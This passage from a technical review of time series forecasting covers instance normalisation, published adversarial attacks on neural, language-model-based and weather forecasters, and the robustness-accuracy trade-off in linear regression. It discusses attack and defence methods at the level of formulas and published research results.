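The SAN method divides the window into slices, rescales each one separately, and predicts the mean and standard deviation of future slices from those of past ones. In Zhang and Xiao's tests, its results were mostly close to RevIN's. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Distribution Shift in Time Series Forecasting with Instance Normalization Flows*, replace the fixed statistics with a learned, reversible transformation. Berthelier and colleagues argue that this amounts to the usual statistics plus a linear layer fitted to validation data.

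Berthelier and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, which applies a fixed offset and scale factor to the output for each group of series. On artificial data in which the gap between past and future was constant within each group, the correction reduced the error by 15% when they set its starting values from the training data. It did not work on real data, where the gap varied over time even for a single customer.

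### One bad reading

The mean and standard deviation are sensitive to extreme values. If a window of 96 readings has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault replaces one typical reading with 50, the mean becomes about 50/96 = 0.52. The average squared reading becomes about (95 + 2,500)/96 = 27.0, so the standard deviation becomes √(27.0 − 0.52²), or about 5.2.

Dividing by 5.2 shrinks the ordinary variation in the other 95 readings to about a fifth of its usual size, so the network receives an almost flat window with one spike at 9.6. Step 4 then scales the network's output back up about fivefold, which turns an error of 0.2 into an error of about 1.0, as large as the normal variation of the series. Chronos-2 also compresses extreme values with the function arcsinh, which is roughly linear near zero and logarithmic for large values. This shrinks the spike but does not restore the ordinary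 variation, because the model has already divided by the standard deviation.

In a linear model the squeeze and the stretch mostly cancel. If g multiplies the rescaled window by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant c, then

f(x) = W(x − m) + s·c + m

The bad reading still affects the forecast directly through W and indirectly through m and s·c, but it does not weaken the model's response to the other readings.

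### Medians instead of means

A natural remedy is to replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the readings from their median. A single extreme reading barely changes either one. The proof of equivariance still works, because shifting or rescaling the readings changes the median and the MAD in the same way as the mean and standard deviation.

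In *Noise or Signal?*, Fu and Yang (2025) tested this with DLinear and 336-step windows. They multiplied the MAD by 1.4826, which makes it equal to the standard deviation for normally distributed data. The table shows the MSE on electricity consumption.

| Horizon | No instance normalisation | RevIN | Median and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 13.3 | 104.0 | 12.9 |
| 192 | 15.7 | 92.1 | 15.2 |
| 336 | 22.3 | 56.6 | 18.0 |
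| 720 | 25.0 | 36.8 | 24.9 |

At the shortest horizon, RevIN increased the MSE almost eightfold but only doubled the MAE, so a few very large misses must account for most of the added error. Fu and Yang attribute this to extreme outliers in the windows, but the ratio of standard deviation to MAD averaged more than 100 million on this dataset, far too high for ordinary demand with an occasional spike. The MAD is zero when more than half the readings in a window are identical, so some of the windows were probably flat for long stretches.

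Flat stretches could also explain why Berthelier and colleagues found the opposite. In their tests, RevIN lowered DLinear's error on electricity data from 20.9 to 17.0 for customers from the training set, with 24-step forecasts from 504-step windows. They had removed constant windows, which arise when a dataset records missing values as zeros, and dropped several customers with many gaps. Neither study tested this explanation directly. If it is right, cleaning the data may matter more than the choice of statistic.

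Across all the tests, the median-based method had the best average rank of the five methods compared, but on ETTh2, another of the power transformer datasets, RevIN had a slightly lower MSE at three of four horizons. Both methods did badly on exchange rates 720 days ahead, with an MSE of 0.84 for RevIN and 0.80 for the median-based method, compared with 0.35 for DLinear alone.

These results may not extend to non-linear networks. Dividing by a MAD close to zero produces very large inputs. The later multiplication by the MAD cancels this in DLinear, but not in a non-linear network. The spike in the example above would also enter the network at about 50 instead of 9.6, although the other readings would keep their normal size.

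A spike may also be real. Fu and Yang point out that it may be the start of a more volatile period, in which case a larger standard deviation is a better guide to the future. They tried to allow for this with a rule that chose RevIN for datasets with frequent structural changes and a median-based method for the rest. The rule chose RevIN for electricity, where the MSE at 96 steps was 127.7, and the rule had the worst average rank of the five methods.

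### Non-linear rescaling

Every method so far subtracts one number and divides by another. This changes the level and scale of the readings but not the shape of their distribution, so a window with extreme values on one side still has them after rescaling. Zhang and Xiao's method, NoRIN, replaces the straight-line rescaling with a curve:

z = ε + δ · arcsinh((x − median)/MAD)

Here δ controls how strongly the curve compresses extreme values, and ε corrects for asymmetry. As δ grows, the curve approaches a straight line. In the example window, with δ = 1 and ε = 0, a reading of 1 enters the network as about 1.2 and the faulty reading of 50 as about 5. The forecast passes through the inverse curve, which grows exponentially, so small errors in extreme forecasts become large ones. NoRIN remains equivariant because it applies the curve after removing the level and scale.

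When Zhang and Xiao trained δ and ε together with the network, the curve flattened into a straight line within a few epochs (passes through the training data). They attribute this to a large network's ability to compensate for almost any reshaping of its input, which means that keeping the curve does little to reduce the training loss. They therefore chose δ and ε outside training, starting from a statistical fit to the data and then searching for the values with the lowest validation error.

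NoRIN had a lower MSE than RevIN in 83 of 90 combinations of forecaster, dataset and horizon, by 0.056 on average. About a quarter of that average comes from one combination, TimesNet forecasting exchange rates 720 days ahead, where RevIN's error was 2.27 and varied widely between training runs. Many of the other gains were small. With PatchTST on ETTm1 at 96 steps, for example, the MSE fell from 0.2985 to 0.2967.

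NoRIN also differs from RevIN in more than its curve, so the curve's own benefit is uncertain. NoRIN uses the median and MAD instead of the mean and standard deviation, and it relies on a search over dozens of trial settings, which RevIN does not need. The tests covered exchange rates and the four power transformer datasets, but not the electricity data on which RevIN failed badly with DLinear.

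## How can a small change to the input ruin a forecast?

Random errors in a context window partly cancel out because some push the forecast up and others push it down, but an attacker can choose small changes that all push it the same way. For example, a linear forecaster might predict the next hour's demand as a weighted sum of the last 100 readings, with every weight equal to +0.05 or −0.05. If each reading changes by 10 MW in a random direction, the forecast typically shifts by about 5 MW. If an attacker instead raises every reading with a positive weight and lowers every reading with a negative one, each change adds 0.5 MW and the forecast rises by 50 MW. The attacker's shift is √100 = 10 times the typical random shift, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of readings.

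### Following the gradient

In a neural network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of these weights. It is a list of L numbers, one for each reading, which give the rate at which the loss changes as that reading increases. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the network's parameters, but an attacker leaves the parameters fixed and adjusts the input instead.

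The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every reading by the full limit ε in the direction that increases the error:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

For the linear forecaster above, this finds the worst change in one step. In a neural network, the gradient itself changes as the input moves, so a single large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

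δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + α · sign(∇_δ ℓ(f(x + δₖ), y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces a change outside the perturbation budget with the nearest one inside it. If the limit is 100 MW per reading, the projection reduces a change of 108 MW to 100 MW. If the attacker may alter only certain readings, the projection also sets the changes to all other readings to zero.

The formula contains the true future y, which an attacker does not know when the forecast is made. Zhang and colleagues replace it with the model's own forecast for the unaltered window and search for the change that moves the new forecast furthest from the old one. Before any change, the squared distance between the two forecasts and its gradient are both zero, so a gradient-based search has to start from a small random change.

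### Attacks that only send queries

An attacker without the model's parameters cannot calculate the gradient directly, but can estimate it by sending altered windows and comparing the forecasts. Let J(δ) be the loss after the change δ, and let uᵢ be a change of one unit to reading i alone. For a small number μ, the i-th entry of the gradient is approximately

[J(δ + μuᵢ) − J(δ − μuᵢ)] / 2μ

This takes two queries per reading, or 256 for a window of 128 readings. Zhang and colleagues allowed 500 queries, enough for about two full estimates. That limit may explain why this was the weakest attack they tried.

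SimBA, the stronger query-only attack, works without estimating a gradient. It picks a pattern of changes at random from a fixed list and adds a small amount of it to the window. If the error rises, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise, it subtracts the pattern instead, and if that fails too, it moves on to the next one. The patterns can be single readings, smooth waves or wavelets (short bursts at different positions and scales), and wavelets raised the error most.

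A third approach is to build a substitute model, use its gradients to compute the attack, and apply the same changes to the target model's input. The attack transfers to the extent that both models are sensitive to the same changes.

Query-only attacks also work on language models used as forecasters. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked four older language models through LLMTime, which writes the series as text and has the language model continue it. They also attacked Time-LLM, which adapts a language model to numerical series, and TimeGPT, which is pretrained on time series. The attacker could change each reading by up to 2% of the dataset's mean, and tried to make the forecast resemble random noise. The table gives the MAE for 48-step forecasts from 96 readings on ETTh1, one of the power transformer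 datasets.

| Forecaster | Unaltered input | Random noise | Attack | Rise under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-3.5 | 0.213 | 0.219 | 0.249 | 17% |
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.232 | 15% |
| LLMTime with Llama 2 | 0.244 | 0.237 | 0.251 | 3% |
| LLMTime with Mistral | 0.274 | 0.291 | 0.295 | 8% |
| Time-LLM | 0.202 | 0.231 | 0.248 | 23% |
| TimeGPT | 0.192 | 0.193 | 0.198 | 3% |

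The attack clearly damaged the two GPT models more than noise did, but on Mistral the difference was small. On Time-LLM, noise even produced the larger squared error (0.102 against 0.099). This may be because of how the attack estimates the gradient. It adds one small random change θ to the window, measures how much the loss changes, and divides that by each entry of θ. The next step uses only the signs of the estimate, which either all match the signs of θ or are all opposite. Under the published formula, the attack therefore tries one random change and then applies either its signs or the opposite signs at full strength. A more thorough search could well do more harm, so the small increases in error are weak evidence that these forecasters are robust.

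### Steering a forecast towards a target

The attacks on the language models were targeted, meaning the attacker chose a sequence y* and tried to bring the forecast as close to it as possible. An untargeted attack maximises the error in any direction. The same algorithms work for both, since a targeted attack only replaces y with y* and reverses the sign of the step.

Zhang and colleagues built their targets from the model's clean forecast by scaling it, flipping it, adding a steady drift, or shifting only part of the horizon. They measured success as the percentage of the distance to the target that the attack closed. PGD attacks on TimesFM closed 58–80% of the distance when the target changed the whole forecast, and 27–47% when it changed only a quarter or half of the horizon.

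Other models had negative scores on the partial targets. In one case, the attack left the forecast of UniTS, another foundation model, about seven times as far from the target as it was before. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models smooth over local changes. But an attacker can always score zero by leaving the input window unchanged, so a strongly negative score mainly indicates that the search failed.

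*Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) obtained closer matches with an attack that directly minimises the distance between the forecast and the target and also compares their frequencies. On weather data, it reduced the average distance between PatchTST's forecast and the target from 0.216 to 0.086, compared with 0.125 for PGD. The target was the true future plus 10% of its absolute value. A real attacker would not know the true future, and a forecast that close to it may be more accurate than the original. The experiment is therefore evidence that an attacker can control a forecast, but not that the attack made it worse.

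### Six foundation models under attack

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running untargeted attacks on six foundation models with eight datasets, including road speeds, electricity, solar power, weather, sales and births. The models were earlier versions than the Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 tested in the traffic audit. Each model received 128 readings. The table gives the increase in error divided by the error on clean inputs, so 1 means the error doubled. Each cell shows the lowest and highest of the eight dataset averages.

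| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | not applicable | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | not applicable | 0.52 to 2.50 |

PGD could not be used on Chronos and TabPFN-TS because they sort values into discrete bins, which gives the attacker no usable gradient. All four models in the PGD column use instance normalisation, so rescaling the window does not explain why TimesFM did much worse than the rest.

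TimesFM's error rose by about 15 to 49 times its clean value. Increases this large imply physically impossible forecasts. On road speeds in Seattle, its clean error was 7% of the average speed, so an increase of 27 times that amount brings the error to about twice the average speed. A check that rejects impossible values would catch many such forecasts, but not a plausible wrong forecast produced by a targeted attack.

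The attack budgets were also large. The published averages combine 16 budgets, which let the attacker alter 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the readings by up to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the window's variance. If the data have a variance of 1, the largest budget lets the attacker change every reading by up to one standard deviation. For a window of hourly demand with a standard deviation of 800 MW, that is up to 800 MW in each reading, which an operator would probably notice.

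A budget based on variance depends on the choice of units, because variance is measured in squared units. The same window has a standard deviation of 0.8 gigawatts (GW) and a variance of 0.64, so the largest budget allows changes of 0.64 GW, or 640 megawatts (MW). With the data in megawatts, the variance is 640,000 and the same rule allows changes of 640,000 MW. The budgets are therefore comparable between datasets only if the researcher standardises the data first.

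Zhang and colleagues counted how often each position was among the 25 with the largest gradients, and found that the most recent readings were the most vulnerable. This is expected where recent values carry the most information, as in the toy demand model from the first section, where only the last reading affects the best forecast. When the budget let them alter only part of the window, they altered its final readings by default. Moirai was also sensitive at certain fixed positions, possibly because it divides the window into patches. Longer windows and larger models were often more vulnerable to PGD, as discussed in a later section.

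### Obstructed gradients

SimBA increased TimeMoE's error by an average of 77%, compared with about 30% for PGD, and did more damage than PGD on every dataset. This is suspicious, because PGD uses the model's parameters while SimBA uses only its outputs. Any attack gives only a lower bound on worst-case error, so the larger SimBA figures are a better guide to TimeMoE's robustness than the PGD figures, which make it look like the most robust of the four models.

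The likely reason is TimeMoE's design. It is a mixture of experts, in which a gate sends each time step to a few of many subnetworks. A small change in a reading can alter which subnetworks are used and make the forecast jump. The gradient describes only how the forecast changes while the same subnetworks are used, so it can be small or misleading even when a slightly different input would give a much worse forecast. SimBA compares actual forecasts before and after a change, so it picks up any such jump. Zhang and colleagues propose this explanation, but their comparison does not isolate the gate's effect.

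Researchers on image classifiers call this problem gradient masking. It matters for any claim of robustness that rests on gradient attacks alone, including claims about defences, because a modification that obstructs the gradient can lower the measured error without making the forecast less sensitive to small input changes. The evidence that UniTS is robust is more convincing, since SimBA never raised its error by more than 23%, although PGD more than doubled its error on the sales data.

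### Attacking a few moments or other series

An attacker on a live stream may prefer to alter only a few readings. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attacked one-step forecasts of household electricity use at fewer than 10% of time steps, chosen by the width of the model's prediction interval. They report errors up to 2.42 times as high as under an earlier attack without time-step selection.

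This figure overstates what the selection achieves. It compares one attack with another, rather than with clean data, and counts only the errors at attacked steps. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues say the attack chooses moments when the model is confident, but their rule picks the widest intervals, which normally indicate uncertainty. Many of those moments were demand peaks, when the error may be high even without an attack. In one set of tests, tripling the size of the changes raised the error under the selective attack by only 12%, from 0.230 to 0.257, which suggests that much of the error did not come from the attack.

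When a model forecasts several related series together, an attacker can also distort the forecast of one series by altering only the others. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes such an attack on DeepVAR, a probabilistic model that forecast ten series at once. The attacker first runs PGD on all the other series, then keeps only the changes to the few series that PGD altered most.

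On electricity data, an attack that altered one of the nine other series raised the forecast loss for the target series by 20%, and altering five raised it by 102%. A randomised version, which learns which series to alter and by how much, more than tripled the loss when allowed to alter five series on average. The results on traffic data were weaker. The first attack did not raise the loss when it altered one or three series, but doubled it when it altered all the permitted ones. Protecting only the meter whose readings matter most is therefore not enough if the forecaster also relies on less secure meters nearby.

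Attacking a probabilistic forecaster takes one more step, because the forecaster produces random samples from a distribution of possible futures. The attacker usually targets an average over these samples, such as the mean demand at six o'clock. To calculate the gradient of this average, the attacker writes each sample as a function of the input and a separate random number, such as the predicted mean plus the predicted standard deviation times that number. The attacker then holds the random numbers fixed, computes each sample's gradient in the ordinary way, and averages the gradients over many samples.

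### One reading, many windows

The attacks by Zhang and colleagues treat each context window as a separate input, but successive windows overlap. If a model forecasts every hour from the last 96 hourly readings, the demand at nine o'clock appears in 96 windows. Attacking each window separately might raise that reading by 100 MW for the forecast made at ten and lower it by 100 MW for the one made at eleven, which an attacker who edits the stored record only once cannot do.

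Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, require each reading to have the same change wherever it appears. In the notation of the first section, this moves the maximum outside the average, so the resulting error cannot exceed the usual worst-case error for the same budget.

To find a shared change, Su and colleagues added up each reading's gradients from all the windows that contain it, then took a PGD step. They allowed changes of up to 10% of each reading and tested four neural forecasters. For comparison, they also ran ordinary PGD on each window and picked one change at random where the changes to a reading conflicted. The table gives the average increase in MSE. The last column shows the results when changes computed on one model were applied to the other three.

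| Dataset | PGD, random pick | Summed gradients | Summed gradients, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers (ETTh1) | 4.6% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Electricity | 5.4% | 25.7% | 8.0% |
| Traffic | 1.9% | 9.5% | 2.1% |

These increases are far smaller than those for TimesFM. Consistency is one possible reason, but the models and budgets also differ. Even these smaller increases rely on information that an attacker would not have in real time. The loss uses the true future values, and the gradient sum for a nine o'clock reading includes windows that end as much as 95 hours later. An attacker who had to choose each change as the reading arrived would have to guess those later gradients.

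### Fabricated and hidden storms

Weather models take in far more numbers than a load forecaster, so an attacker can combine more tiny changes. GenCast, a weather model from Google, predicts the global weather from its two most recent states, each with more than five million values on a grid. Weather agencies produce such grids by data assimilation, which combines observations from satellites, stations and other sources with an earlier short-range forecast.

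GenCast is a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a forecast over many steps. This makes it difficult to attack with gradients, because calculating a gradient through all the steps would take too much computation. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) approximated the process with two refinement steps at random noise levels, which they redrew at each iteration of the attack.

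The attack altered the input to a weather forecast two days before a target date, for each of 100 large population centres. The standard deviation of the changes was at most 0.25% of that of the background error, which is the difference between a short-range forecast and the final estimate of the weather. At this limit, the attack raised the predicted wind speed by an average of 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm. Changes of about 0.08% were enough to produce a forecast of extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain.

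The square-root rule from the start of this section helps explain how such small changes can matter. If the forecast responded linearly to five million inputs with independent errors, a perfectly aligned change would have about 2,200 times the effect of a random one of the same size. An aligned change only 0.25% the size of the natural error would therefore move the forecast more than five times as far as the natural error does. This is only a rough guide, because real weather errors are correlated and the model is not linear.

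Imgrund and colleagues also used the attack to hide real events. It removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan from the forecast and moved the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. It also hid the European heat wave of 2006, but the new forecast of 5–10 °C around the North Sea in summer would have looked odd to a meteorologist. A statistical test for excess noise detected at most about 3% of the attacks that fabricated extreme weather, even assuming the defender knew the natural error variance exactly.

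A forecaster that is insensitive to random noise can still be open to attack. The developers of FourCastNet, another weather model, found that random noise in its starting conditions barely changed the average forecast. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) computed changes to the input that made its 24-hour temperature forecast resemble a chosen state from 120 hours ahead. This first attack did not limit the size of the changes. They then restricted the attack to the temperature field or to South America, and added a penalty for abrupt changes. Without the penalty, the altered region was visible as a patch on the map.

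### How realistic is the attacker's access?

The attacks with the largest effects require the model's parameters. These are public for GenCast and many foundation models, so if an operator uses a released model unchanged, an attacker can compute its gradients without access to the operator's system. An attacker can't do this with a private model, and Su and colleagues' results suggest that attacks developed on a substitute model and then transferred may do much less damage.

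An attacker without the model's parameters may be able to use queries instead, depending on how often the service runs the model. A cloud forecasting service may answer thousands of requests an hour, but a weather agency runs its model on its own schedule. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 queries to a model with a 12-hour time step would take about 500 days.

The attacker must also be able to alter the input, which is often harder than obtaining the model. The GenCast attack changes the grid after data assimilation, whereas someone who controls a satellite can change only its observations. Imgrund and colleagues set their budget below the total influence of an average satellite, but this does not guarantee that the satellite could produce the required change at each grid point. They did not run the attack through a real assimilation system. The attacker would also have to keep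 up the deception as new observations and forecasts arrived over the following two days.

An attack on load forecasting may require less, since an intruder in a utility's database could edit the stored readings directly. Other kinds of sabotage, such as deleting the data, might be simpler, but operators may continue to trust the forecast after a subtle change. With models that forecast vehicle paths, another driver can alter the input just by driving differently.

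Arif and colleagues cite a 2014 intrusion at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration as evidence that attackers can reach weather systems. The intrusion compromised four websites and temporarily disrupted satellite image feeds. It shows that outsiders can interrupt the data, but making precise changes without detection is considerably harder.

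## Why would robustness cost a forecaster accuracy?

An accurate forecaster has to respond to real changes in its input, and an attacker exploits the same response. For linear models, researchers can calculate how much accuracy a developer must give up to weaken that response. The calculations also show that the loss is almost zero in some cases, and that training for robustness improves accuracy on ordinary data in others.

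### A forecaster with one weight

In the toy demand model from the first section, each hour's departure from the usual load is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise. Let the noise be normally distributed with variance 1. The departures then have a variance of 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.26. The forecaster multiplies the last reading x by a weight w, so its error is

e = (0.9 − w)x + noise

and its clean error, the mean of e², is

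C = 1 + 5.26(0.9 − w)²

Now suppose an attacker may shift the reading by up to ε. This moves the forecast by up to ε|w|, and it does most harm when it pushes the forecast further in the direction in which it is already wrong. The size of the error then grows from |e| to |e| + ε|w|. Squaring this and averaging gives the worst-case error:

W = C + 2ε|w| · √(2/π) · √C + ε²w²

The factor √(2/π), about 0.8, is the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows the result for ε = 1.

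| Weight w | Clean error C | Worst-case error W | Robustness ratio W/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| 0.7 | 1.21 | 2.93 | 2.42 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 3.00 | 2.03 |
| 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 1.00 |

Worst-case error is lowest at a weight of about 0.70. The forecaster with this weight has a worst-case error 10% lower than the most accurate forecaster's, and a clean error 21% higher. Reducing the weight further raises both errors, although the robustness ratio keeps improving.

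Reducing the weight from 0.9 to 0.8 achieves about three-quarters of the possible reduction in worst-case error, with a quarter of the increase in clean error that the full reduction would require. Clean error is lowest at w = 0.9, so a small change in the weight hardly affects it, whereas worst-case error starts to fall immediately. Clean error also rises less when the budget is smaller. With ε = 0.5, the best weight is about 0.81, which raises clean error by 4% and lowers worst-case error from 1.92 to 1.87. When ε exceeds about 2.6, slightly more than one standard deviation of the series, the best weight is zero.

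These figures depend on what the attacker knows. To push every forecast in the harmful direction, the attacker must know the sign of the error, which depends on noise that has not yet occurred. An attacker who knows only the model and the reading can raise the error of the 0.9 forecaster to 1.81, not 3.25. Against this attacker, reducing the weight to 0.8 increases the error to 1.99, because the forecaster's own error becomes partly predictable from the reading and the attacker can add to it. For ε = 1, the most accurate weight is therefore also the most robust, and there is no trade-off. Most of the theory below assumes the better-informed attacker, so it may overstate how much accuracy a forecaster must give up to defend against a real one.

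### Sensitivity and the horizon

In the toy series, the effect of one reading fades quickly, so a shift of ε in the last reading moves the best 24-hour forecast by only 0.08ε.

A forecaster that extends trends behaves very differently. Suppose it draws a straight line through the last two readings and continues it for h steps:

forecast = x(t) + h[x(t) − x(t−1)] = (h + 1)x(t) − h·x(t−1)

An attacker who raises the last reading by ε and lowers the one before it by ε moves the forecast by (2h + 1)ε. At a horizon of 24 hours, two changes of 10 MW move the forecast by 490 MW.

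Removing this sensitivity reduces accuracy if the quantity moves in straight lines, because an accurate forecaster then needs these large weights. If the quantity returns to a usual level, as in the toy model, the straight-line forecaster is both inaccurate and fragile, and a better model is more accurate and more robust.

Anand and Pappas derive a general version for Spacetime, a deep state-space forecaster. Such a model summarises the past in a list of numbers, called the state, and multiplies it by a matrix at each step. With the non-linear layers removed, the whole forecaster multiplies the context window by a single matrix, H. If the attacker's changes have a Euclidean length of 1 (the square root of the sum of their squares), the largest possible shift in the forecast is the largest singular value of H, the greatest factor by which H can stretch a vector. This shift can grow exponentially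 with the horizon if the matrix that generates the forecast makes the state grow at each step. It can also grow exponentially with the length of the window if the matrices that process the window are unstable.

In their experiments on a noisy sine wave, the error under attack rose with both the horizon and the window length. This is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. In the horizon test, the relevant matrix had a growth factor between 0.998 and 1.003 per step, too close to 1 for noticeable exponential growth. In the window-length test, the encoder, which reads the window, had a stable matrix.

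### The trade-off for linear forecasters

A developer who wants the lowest worst-case error has to solve a min-max problem:

min over f of E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

The developer chooses the forecaster f, and the attacker then chooses the most harmful allowed change δ to each window. Adversarial training approximates this by averaging over the training windows and, for a neural network, using an attack such as PGD instead of finding the exact maximum.

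For a linear forecaster f(x) = w·x, the inner maximum has a simple formula. The attacker can shift the forecast by at most ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is called the dual norm and depends on the budget. If every reading may change by up to ε, it is the sum of the absolute weights. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, it is the Euclidean length of the list of weights. With normally distributed inputs and noise, the worst-case error is

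W = C + 2ε‖w‖\* · √(2/π) · √C + ε²‖w‖\*²

which is the toy formula with ‖w‖\* in place of |w|. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, prove it for Euclidean budgets and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, use the version for any budget norm and for correlated inputs, which suits time series better.

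Javanmard and colleagues minimise λC + W for different values of λ to find the lowest worst-case error possible at each level of clean error. A very large λ gives the most accurate model, and λ = 0 gives the most robust one. In their setting, every solution is the true weights divided by a single number that is at least 1. The robust model therefore uses the same inputs in the same proportions, but responds less strongly. No linear model can achieve a lower worst-case error at the same clean error, even with unlimited data. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020) similarly finds that the clean error of the most robust model rises with the budget until it equals the worst-case error, which happens when all the weights are zero.

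### When robustness is nearly free

Dohmatob and Scetbon ask when an accurate linear model can also be robust. They split the input into uncorrelated patterns, ordered from most to least variable. In a week of demand readings, one of the most variable patterns might be the overall level, and one of the least variable might be a slight difference between neighbouring hours.

Whether robustness reduces accuracy depends on how much the true rule relies on weak patterns. When the Euclidean norm of the attacker's change is limited, a forecaster can be robust without losing accuracy if the squared weights on the patterns fall faster than 1/k, where k is a pattern's rank. If they fall more slowly, an accurate model needs many weak patterns. Each adds little accuracy because it varies little, but an attacker can imitate it with a small change to the input. The true rule itself can then have a large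 worst-case error, although a less accurate model would be robust.

"Free" here means that the worst-case error is within a constant factor of the best possible, so the result does not rule out a 10% or 20% increase in error, as in the toy model.

When an attacker can change every reading slightly, a long list of small weights can make a forecaster vulnerable. Suppose the next value of a series is exactly the sum of the last 168 readings, weighted 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/168, and the readings are independent with variance 1. The true rule has a clean error of zero, but its weights add up to 5.7, so an attacker who can change each reading by up to 0.2 can shift the forecast by 1.14, for a squared error of 1.30. Keeping only the ten largest weights raises clean error to 0.09 but lowers worst-case error to 0.71, because the other 158 weights account for about half of the possible shift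 and only 5% of the variance. Dohmatob and Scetbon prove that with weights of this kind and a suitably small attack budget, the true rule's disadvantage grows without limit as the number of inputs increases.

They also give a simple method for finding a nearly optimal robust model, which is to minimise clean error plus ε²‖w‖\*². In the toy model with ε = 1, this gives a weight of 0.76, a clean error of 1.11 and a worst-case error of 2.95. The worst-case error is within 1% of the minimum, and clean error increases by about half as much as it does in the model that reaches that minimum.

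### When training data are scarce

The trade-off curve describes models chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution. A model trained on a limited record also fits some of the noise in that record, which makes its weights too large. Shrinking the weights can then lower both kinds of error.

Javanmard and colleagues calculated how clean error changes with the training budget for different amounts of data. With fewer training examples than weights, adversarial training with a small or moderate budget lowered clean error. The reduction was steeper when the two numbers were closer, and it shrank again as the examples increasingly outnumbered the weights. With ten examples per weight, clean error was almost level for very small budgets and then rose. Simulations with 1,000 weights closely matched the calculated trade-off curves.

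A linear load forecaster probably has enough data that making it more robust would reduce its accuracy. With 168 hourly inputs, one year of data provides about 52 windows per weight, although these windows overlap and so contain less information than independent examples would. Deep forecasters can have far more parameters relative to their data. Anand and Pappas found that adversarial training lowered the clean error of their electricity forecaster, which they attribute to reduced overfitting. A later section examines this result.

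*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) studies linear models with more weights than training examples. Many different sets of weights can then fit the training data perfectly. At every training budget below a certain threshold, adversarial training selects the same perfect fit, the one with the smallest ‖w‖\*. Just above the threshold, the model abruptly stops fitting the training data exactly.

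### When adversarial training equals a weight penalty

The formula for the inner maximum also shows how adversarial training relates to ordinary regularisation. If the loss is the absolute error, the attacked loss on a window is

|e| + ε‖w‖\*

Averaged over all windows, this is the usual MAE plus a penalty of ε‖w‖\* on the weights. Adversarial training of a linear forecaster is therefore exactly the same as training with this penalty, so the developer does not need to run any attacks. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) includes this among the cases where robustification and regularisation are equivalent.

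With squared error, the attacked loss is

(|e| + ε‖w‖\*)² = e² + 2ε‖w‖\*|e| + ε²‖w‖\*²

For a Euclidean budget, the last term is the ridge regression penalty on the sum of squared weights. The middle term also depends on the error, so the total penalty is stronger when the model fits badly. The total therefore matches a standard penalty exactly only under further conditions.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training matches ridge or lasso regression when each input averages zero, all outcomes are positive, and the weights are small enough that no forecast can exceed the true outcome. A Euclidean budget gives a ridge solution, and a budget for each input gives a solution of the lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute weights and sets some weights to zero. The match is approximate when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients,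 adversarial training with a budget for each input produced almost the same weights as the lasso.

However, adversarial training sets every weight to exactly zero above a certain budget, whereas ridge regression only shrinks them. Adversarial training also has a practical advantage over the lasso, because the theory gives a suitable budget that does not depend on the noise variance, while a suitable lasso penalty does.

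The connection between robustness and regularisation is older than adversarial training. According to *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret studied least-squares regression that guards against errors in the data, and linked it to penalised regression. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) derives the lasso by limiting the overall size of the errors in each input variable across the whole training set. In a load forecaster, for example, one limit would cover every training value of "demand 24 hours ago". This derivation uses the square root of the total squared error, so its penalty is not numerically the same as one added to the squared error.

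The penalty on a model's weights has to suit the kind of attack it is meant to resist. Ridge regression penalises the Euclidean length of the weights, so it may treat 168 equal weights with a length of 1 as small. But their absolute values add up to √168, or about 13, so an attacker who can change every reading by a small amount can move the forecast by about 13 times that amount. For models that fit the training data perfectly using weights with the smallest possible Euclidean length, Ribeiro and colleagues' bound on the damage from such attacks grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

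### Hidden states and the Kalman filter

Many series are noisy measurements of something that a forecaster cannot observe directly. A tracker may report only a car's position, for example, while a prediction of its path also needs its velocity. The standard linear model describes the hidden state s, here position and velocity, and the measurement y:

s(t+1) = A·s(t) + process noise

y(t) = M·s(t) + measurement noise

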